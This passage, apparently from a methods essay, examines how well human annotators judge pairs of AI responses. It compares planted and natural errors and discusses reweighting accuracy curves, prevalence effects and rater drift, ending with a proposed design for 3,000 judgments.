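| Rule that one description broke | Judgments | Share that favored the compliant description |
|---|---|---|
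| Name what the lecturer is pointing at | 129 | 89.1% |
| Use the terms on the slide | 103 | 82.5% |
| Describe only what is visible | 75 | 60.0% |
| Follow the prescribed style | 65 | 56.9% |
| Do not repeat what the lecturer says | 72 | 48.6% |
| Keep to the length limit | 97 | 16.5% |

On pairs that tested the length rule, the raters overwhelmingly preferred the description that broke it. In one of these pairs, the description that follows the rule says only that the lecturer is pointing to one symbol, "phi of x sub i". The longer one also reads out the equation that contains the symbol. The standard penalizes the extra length because a description has to fit into a pause in the lecture, and half of the available pauses lasted half a second or less.

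But as Psychias and Gao point out, the raters heard each description by itself, so a long one never drowned out the lecturer. This makes the preference look quite reasonable, since a listener who cannot see the slide may well want to hear the equation if it doesn't make her miss any of the lecture. The researchers had intended length to be the one defect that made the longer description clearly worse, but the listeners found that description more informative. Counting their choices as errors would give an accuracy of 16.5% on length, which would be a poor measure of how carefully they listened.

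Across all six rules, about 62% of decided judgments favored the compliant description, although raters agreed with each other 70.4% of the time on controlled pairs. Some of that agreement therefore came from a shared preference for what the standard forbids, so the higher agreement on constructed pairs is weak evidence that people judge them more accurately.

### Students who met both kinds of bug

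*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the work of a much larger group, 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland, who worked with programs containing natural or planted bugs. The students wrote prompts for the language model GPT-4o-mini, which returned programs, and hidden tests checked each one. If a program failed, the student saw it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, GPT-4o-mini planted a bug in it, and the student saw the first altered version that ran but failed the tests.

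The planted bugs were small. One program counted each negative number twice, for example, and another started a loop one position too late. The instructions warned students that the code was likely to contain mistakes, but the software did not show which bugs were deliberate. The table includes a student's first faulty program on each task only if it came in reply to her first prompt.

| | Natural bug | Injected bug |
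|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 45.4% | 67.6% |
| Student wrote a new prompt first | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Success after editing | 63.3% | 92.2% |
| Success after a new prompt | 43.3% | 87.7% |
| Success overall | 51.2% | 89.9% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 24 | 4 |

Pădurean and colleagues decline to interpret these figures as a comparison of difficulty, even though injected bugs look much easier. The students who met an injected bug had already written a prompt good enough to produce a correct program. When they chose to write another prompt, the study counted it as a success if the new program passed the tests before the software injected a bug. These students only had to write a working prompt again, so their 87.7% success rate hardly measures how difficult the injected bug was.

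Success after editing is a better measure, because students had to change the faulty code themselves. But injected and natural bugs still arose in different situations. Stronger students probably saw more injected bugs, because their prompts worked more often. Easier tasks also produced more injected bugs, but that can't fully explain why students succeeded more often with them, since the same difference appeared within each of the four tasks that had enough data.

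The study also measures how well students repair bugs, whereas an annotator has to detect them, and a bug can be hard to repair but easy to detect, or the reverse. The students already knew from the tests that the program was wrong and had seen a case where it failed. Planted bugs do tend to be local, since half of the successful and unsuccessful edits to them changed no more than four characters. Natural bugs often came from a misunderstanding of the task. In one session, a student's prompt produced a program that reversed part of a list when the task was to sort it. Repairing that program means replacing most of it, but an annotator who saw it next to a program that sorts would probably notice the difference at once. She might well miss a loop that starts one position too late, even though that bug is easy to repair.

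### The earlier criticism of seeded errors

Software engineers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called error seeding. If testers find 80% of the planted errors, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones too, provided the two kinds are equally hard to find.

*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) collects the objections to this assumption. People who seed errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define and overlook kinds that occur naturally. They also have to deliberately invent errors that programmers make without noticing. In practice, seeding has given good estimates of the number of easy errors remaining but poor estimates for difficult ones. Aurigemma and Panko argue that a seeder needs a taxonomy of real errors, the frequency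 of each type, and some knowledge of how visible an error is in a given position.

They therefore tested people and software on natural errors. Business students had built spreadsheets from a written description of a company, and 44 of these spreadsheets contained 97 errors. Other students inspected one spreadsheet each and found 54 of the errors (56%). Five more students ran two automatic checking tools on the same spreadsheets and recorded whether each tool had usefully flagged each error. They recorded five useful flags out of a possible 970.

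The tools had performed far better in earlier studies with seeded errors. In one study the best tool caught 84% of them, and in another the average was 27%. Those seeded errors were mostly of kinds the tools were designed to catch. In contrast, 84% of the natural errors were planning mistakes, where the student misunderstood what to calculate before typing anything. A wrong plan can still produce a regular formula, which leaves the software nothing to flag.

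Aurigemma and Panko conclude that people, unlike the software, did about as well on natural errors as in studies with seeded ones. This is weak evidence against a large difference for human annotators. They say people usually find 50% to 80% of seeded errors, though people found only 37% in one study they describe in detail. The 56% result for natural errors is within that usual range, but the range is wide. The people, spreadsheets and errors also differed between studies, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points.

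The mix of errors alone could produce a difference of that size. People found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the execution errors (such as typing the wrong number). Execution errors were 16% of the natural total, so at those rates people would find about 51% of a set with the natural mix. (The 56% includes four errors that the researchers could not classify.) If a seeder reversed the proportions, because execution errors are easier to invent than planning errors, people would find about 66%, even though no single error had become easier to find.

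Modern pipelines address part of this criticism. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests how precisely language models repair code, randomly picks a bug type from a published classification of software defects and the lines available for editing. A language model then changes one of those lines, and the pipeline keeps the result only if the program fails its tests. Random selection limits the influence of anyone's idea of a good bug, but it does not reproduce how often each type occurs in real programs.

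The pipeline also combines up to four bugs in one program, which allows a comparison between one flaw and several. On tasks that mostly call software libraries, the share of bugs that the language models fixed varied by less than 5% between programs with one bug and programs with four. This roughly fits the assumption behind the formula 1 − (1 − *v*)^*k* that each flaw has the same chance of being noticed whatever else is wrong. But on competitive programming problems, debugging became harder as the number of bugs increased, so the formula may overestimate the chance of noticing at least one flaw there. These results come from language models trying to repair every bug, whereas people comparing two responses need to notice only one flaw.

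Selection can instead make constructed errors harder. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* discarded 1,838 of its 7,589 single-line examples because at least seven of nine language models had repaired them perfectly, so the remaining examples are harder than the pipeline's usual output. OpenAI's contractors planted bugs that a language model sometimes missed, and people also found these harder to catch than natural bugs. The hardware result was the opposite, but its synthetic bugs had not been filtered this way. How researchers make and select errors seems to matter more than whether the errors are natural or planted.

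### Looking natural and being equally hard to catch

Researchers often defend constructed errors by showing that experts cannot tell them from real ones. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide such evidence in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*. They asked language models to imitate beginners' logical errors on 37 Java exercises, for which they had more than 74,000 different student submissions. Two of the researchers then judged 205 programs by students and 196 by a language model, without knowing which were which. They guessed each program's source and rated how plausible its error was for a beginner.

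Keramati and colleagues conclude that the generated errors are "functionally indistinguishable" from authentic ones. Only one of the two judges assessed each program, except for doubtful cases, which they discussed, so the test does not measure how consistent such verdicts are. Even if the conclusion is right, the generated errors may not be as hard to catch as the real ones, because a set of realistic errors can still leave out many kinds that students make.

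The researchers told the language models to put exactly one logical error in each program, so the generated programs could not represent the student programs that contained several faults or had an awkward structure. The generated errors also show signs of a narrower range. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given a plain instruction, its programs for the same exercise differed from one another by 63 editing steps on average. When it also criticized and revised its own work, the average fell to 47. Although this second method reduced variety, it produced the programs closest to real student code, and those programs were used in the blind test.

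The measure of closeness could not have detected this, because it compares each generated program with the most similar student program. A model that produced only the most common student mistake would score very well. To find which student errors are missing, a researcher would have to look for a generated counterpart to each one.

An example shows how the omission affects accuracy. Suppose 70% of real errors are of a familiar kind that 60% of annotators notice, and 30% are of an unusual kind that only 10% notice. A language model imitates the familiar kind perfectly and never produces the unusual kind. An expert who looks at one program at a time will find nothing artificial in the generated errors. But if annotators compare a faulty program with a sound one, and guess when they don't notice the error, they will be right on 80% of the constructed pairs and only 72.5% of the natural ones.

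A blind test also shows the expert only one program at a time, while a preference annotator sees two, so the test cannot measure how much a near-identical copy would help an annotator find the error.

Constructed errors may still be useful even if experts can tell them from natural ones in a blind test. An expert might recognize a generated program by its tidy variable names, which don't affect whether annotators spot the faulty loop. An accuracy curve shows how often annotators choose the better response, so the researcher has to measure that on both constructed and natural pairs.

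A researcher could test whether constructed pairs behave like natural ones with three versions of the same comparison. Suppose a chatbot omits the boiling step from a bean recipe without being told to, and an expert confirms the mistake.

- In the fully natural pair, the faulty recipe appears next to a sound recipe that a chatbot wrote independently.
- In the corrected pair, it appears next to a copy of itself with the boiling restored.
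- In the planted pair, the independently written sound recipe appears next to a copy with the boiling removed.

Different annotators would judge each version. The corrected and planted pairs each contain two nearly identical recipes, with the same step missing from one, so a difference in accuracy between these pairs would suggest that natural and planted errors are not equally easy to notice. The fully natural and corrected pairs contain the same natural error, so a difference in accuracy between them would come from the other ways two independent recipes differ, including any other flaws and a change in the overall quality gap. Experts would need to grade that gap before the researcher could attribute the difference to the format of the pair.

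The experiment would need about 1,090 independent judgments of each version, spread over many prompts and many kinds of error, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80% accuracy.

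## Estimating the error rate of a natural dataset

To estimate the error rate of her dataset, a developer has to combine the accuracy curve with a count of how many of her pairs fall at each quality gap. She needs the count even if annotators treat constructed and natural pairs alike, because the experiment and the dataset contain different mixtures of easy and hard pairs.

### Reweighting the curve

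The expected error rate is

error = Σ *s*(*d*) × (1 − *A*(*d*)),

where *s*(*d*) is the share of the dataset's pairs at gap *d*, *A*(*d*) is the accuracy there, and Σ means adding up over the gap levels. The annotator from the worked example, with a sensitivity of 1.2 and a lapse rate of 6%, is right on 64%, 75%, 89% and 95% of pairs at gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 steps. The table applies her error rates to an experiment with equal numbers of pairs at each gap, and to an invented natural dataset where most pairs are close.

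| Gap | Error rate | Share of experiment | Points of error | Share of dataset | Points of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 25% | 9.00 | 50% | 18.00 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 6.25 | 30% | 7.50 |
| 2 | 11% | 25% | 2.75 | 15% | 1.65 |
| 3 | 5% | 25% | 1.25 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 19% | | 27% |

The annotator works equally well on both datasets, but makes nearly 50% more errors on the natural one. About two thirds of those errors are on half-step pairs, so the estimate depends mostly on the accuracy measured on those pairs.

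*Model‐based image restoration targeting higher‐dose digital mammography* similarly cautions against expecting the same improvement in clinical diagnosis as in its experiment. Its method for cleaning up X-ray images raised readers' accuracy by 6 percentage points, but the experiment used contrast levels tuned to each reader's own threshold.

The developer needs to measure the share of pairs at each gap as carefully as the error curve. If half of the pairs recorded at 0.5 really had a gap of 0.1, where this annotator errs 47% of the time, the total error rate would be 30%. Noise in the measured gap tends to lower the estimate, because it makes close pairs look further apart than they are. If a third of the pairs with a gap of 0.5 were recorded at 1, the estimate would fall to 26%. The developer should therefore have the same experts grade the gaps in the experiment and in a random sample of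 her dataset.

### Adding surface differences

If accuracy also depends on a surface difference *z*, the sum runs over every combination of gap and surface difference:

error = Σ *s*(*d*, *z*) × (1 − *A*(*d*, *z*)).

Suppose the dataset keeps the same quality gaps, but one response in every pair is longer, and length influences the annotator as much as in the worked example. She errs on 22% of the dataset if the better response is longer in 80% of pairs at each gap, and on 37% if the worse response is longer in 80% of pairs at each gap.

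Some combinations may be missing from the experiment. In *JudgmentBench*, for instance, the worse response in the original pairs was almost never the longer one. The researcher then has to extrapolate, and the result depends on the formula she chooses.

Suppose a researcher has measured an accuracy of 75% on one-step pairs of equal length and 86% on those where the better response is longer, but has no pairs where the worse response is longer. If extra length in the worse response lowers the log-odds of a correct label as much as extra length in the better response raises them, accuracy on the missing pairs is 59%. If it lowers them twice as much, accuracy is 41%. If the two effects are instead equal in percentage points, accuracy is about 65%. When such pairs make up a fifth of the dataset, the choice among these assumptions changes the estimated overall error rate by almost 5 points.

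Adding surface features leaves more cells of the grid empty. Four levels of quality gap, three length categories, two tones and two formats make 48 cells, which would take 4,800 pairs to fill at 100 per cell. A model that adds up the separate effects can be fitted with far fewer pairs, but using it means assuming, for example, that a confident tone has the same effect in a short response as in a long one.

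### The equal-difficulty assumption and how to test it

Reweighting assumes that constructed and natural pairs with the same recorded gap and surface difference have the same average error rate, though individual pairs can differ. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because LLM judges missed more real hardware bugs than synthetic ones in the same designs.

The researcher can test the assumption on natural pairs with checkable answers. Experts grade the gaps, she predicts the error rate from the curve, and then the same annotators judge the pairs. Suppose she predicts 27% and observes 33% in 600 judgments. If each point on the curve comes from 288 judgments and all judgments are independent, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the natural pairs are probably harder than the curve implies.

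A matching overall error rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because error rates of 42% at half a step and 15% at one step, instead of 36% and 25%, would also produce 27% overall. She should compare predicted and observed errors at each gap, and separately for pairs where the worse response is longer.

Finding suitable pairs takes some work. Kamoi and colleagues, who collected natural errors for ReaLMistake, found grade-school math too easy for the language models of the time. They also avoided tasks that needed expert knowledge or very long documents, because people would have struggled to check the answers. Their tasks needed only high-school math and facts from Wikipedia, with inputs of a few hundred words. Newer models would need harder tasks. The prompts can also be less natural than the errors, since GPT-4 inserted false facts into some of the questions.

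The test covers only requests with checkable answers. A curve that correctly predicts errors on factual questions could still mispredict them on letters of complaint, where the developer has to rely on expert opinion for the gold label.

### Conditions that reweighting cannot correct

Reweighting changes how much each cell counts but not the accuracy measured in it, which depends partly on the conditions of the experiment. Participants who know that researchers are testing them may read more carefully than they would in ordinary work, and annotators on a production job may be tired or in a hurry.

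If fatigue raised the example annotator's lapse rate from 6% to 16%, her error rate on the natural dataset would rise from 27% to 30%. If haste cut her sensitivity by a third, her error rate would rise to 33%. Neither change could be detected by choosing different shares. The simplest precaution is to run the experiment with the same pay, time limits and session length as the real job.

Annotators also learn during a session how often to expect an error. The mixture of pairs therefore not only sets the weights in the sum but may also change how people read.

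### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, where people look for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people become much less accurate when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

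Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect among breast-cancer specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer, including the inserted ones. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 inserted cases in one session, half of which had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

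The radiologists in the later session also knew that they were in a study, so prevalence was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The combined effect is still informative for a developer, because moving from a test session to ordinary work usually changes both the prevalence and whether people know they are being studied.

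Rarity seems to affect how much evidence people demand before reporting a target more than it affects how well they can see it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded about 1.8 standard deviations more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

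How often each type of target appears may also matter. Players of a smartphone airport-security game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, by contrast, reports no increase in misses when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

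### From finding a target to choosing between two responses

An annotator who must choose between two responses cannot answer "nothing there", so demanding more evidence should affect the choice less. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* supports this. Participants picked the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. Three experiments with about 40 adults each found no detectable prevalence effect under these instructions, but strong effects under the usual instructions.

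The prevalence effect can return when people also have to decide whether there is anything to report. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which people first picked the most similar item and then said whether it was the target. The effect reappeared in the second answer. A tie option requires a similar decision from annotators, who have to say whether the difference is large enough to report.

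Fingerprint comparison is closer to preference annotation, since people look at two prints and say whether they match. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, both trainees and novices leaned more strongly towards "match" when matches were common. If most response pairs are nearly equal, annotators might likewise lean towards calling ties.

They could also drift the other way. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that when one category became rare in a sorting task, people who received feedback became stricter about what belonged in it, while those without feedback became looser. Preference annotators rarely learn whether they were right, so after many close pairs they may start to treat trivial differences as real ones. In visual search, though, a lack of feedback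 usually weakens the prevalence effect without reversing it.

Forced choice doesn't help if the annotator never reads the sentence with the error. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. An annotator whose mind wanders still has to pick a response, so she will guess or choose by length.

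The prevalence effect probably carries over in part to response pairs, but none of these studies measured it there. If the full difference in the mammogram study applied, annotators would notice 88% of errors in a test session and 70% in ordinary work, and by the formula ½ + *v*/2 their accuracy would fall from 94% to 85%. The true fall may well be smaller, because a suspicion too faint to justify reporting a cancer can still decide a choice between two responses.

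Planted errors can change how people read. Becker and colleagues had participants look for a letter T that was present in 10% of 250 displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays, each with a T and followed by feedback, made participants better at finding the letter in the original 250. In later experiments, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays contained the same kind of target, and the results suggested that it came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. If a study plants many wrong dates, annotators may get better at noticing wrong dates in natural responses but remain poor at noticing missing steps.

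### Whether a curve stays valid

A developer may want to use a curve for months or years, during which people's standards can change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only comparisons between models whose versions had not changed. Voters saw two anonymous answers and could prefer either one, call a tie, or say both were bad.

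For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Such votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period. The increase also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared votes from the same network address over time, so a changing pool of voters cannot fully explain it. People who first voted in later months were also harsher.

Choices between the two answers were steadier. From January to August 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes with a winner, with no trend. The 95% interval for the total change over those months was about 2 points either way. The stronger model's share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, but there were few votes then, covering few models.

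This is encouraging for curves based on forced choice. A curve that counts every answer other than the better response as an error would not have stayed valid. The share of votes cast for either model fell by 1.96 points a month in 2024, and about two thirds of those votes went to the stronger model. Over 7.4 months, "accuracy" measured this way would have dropped by nearly 10 points, even though voters who chose a model were as likely as before to choose the stronger one.

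The evidence is indirect, because the stronger model does not always give the better answer and its rating comes from the same votes. The prompts also varied while the models stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues still found the trend after controlling for language, topic and difficulty, but the data contained no prompt or response text, so they could not compare votes on identical pairs.

They removed most of the drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change from comparisons that did not involve that model and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An annotation project could estimate and subtract drift in the same way using a fixed set of response pairs, which would also hold the prompts constant.

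### A combined design for 3,000 judgments

A researcher with a budget of 3,000 judgments could recruit 100 annotators and give each of them 30 pairs, mixed in random order.

| Pairs | Judgments | Per annotator | What they identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null pairs | 200 | 2 | Position bias, and how often people report a difference that isn't there |
| Ladder pairs | 900 | 9 | Sensitivity from the middle gaps, lapse rate from the widest |
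| Length-reversed pairs | 500 | 5 | The pull of length |
| Planted errors | 600 | 6 | How accuracy changes with the harm an error could do |
| Natural pairs with checkable answers | 800 | 8 | Whether the curve predicts errors on natural pairs |

The length-reversed pairs are ladder pairs in which the researcher has made the worse response the longer one. Different annotators should see the original and reversed versions of a pair, so that nobody recognizes the better response. For every pair, annotators can first report a tie but must then choose one response, so that the researcher can tell a change in how readily they report ties from a change in accuracy.

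If the developer is collecting labels anyway, the researcher should scatter the 30 test pairs among 270 ordinary ones, much as Evans and colleagues scattered their mammograms. Planted errors would then appear in only 2% of pairs, and the annotators would work under normal conditions. They should know that some pairs are tests, but not which ones, and they should get no feedback. Comparing accuracy on test pairs early and late in the job would show whether it declines, as it might with fatigue.

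The budget covers only the annotators' judgments, not the experts' work checking the constructed pairs and grading the gaps. Length is the only surface difference varied on purpose. Measuring the effect of tone or formatting would need a few hundred more judgments for each.

The researcher should fit the curve to the constructed pairs and write down her predictions for the natural pairs before looking at them. If the predictions fail, she can fit a separate sensitivity for natural pairs. In the earlier example, if the observed error rate were 33% instead of the predicted 27%, the fitted sensitivity would be 0.8 instead of 1.2. Applying the corrected curve to the rest of the dataset still assumes that requests without checkable answers need the same correction.

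She should also keep some of the pairs unchanged and have new annotators judge them every few months. With 300 judgments each time, she could reliably detect only changes in accuracy of about 7 points or more, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for several rounds.
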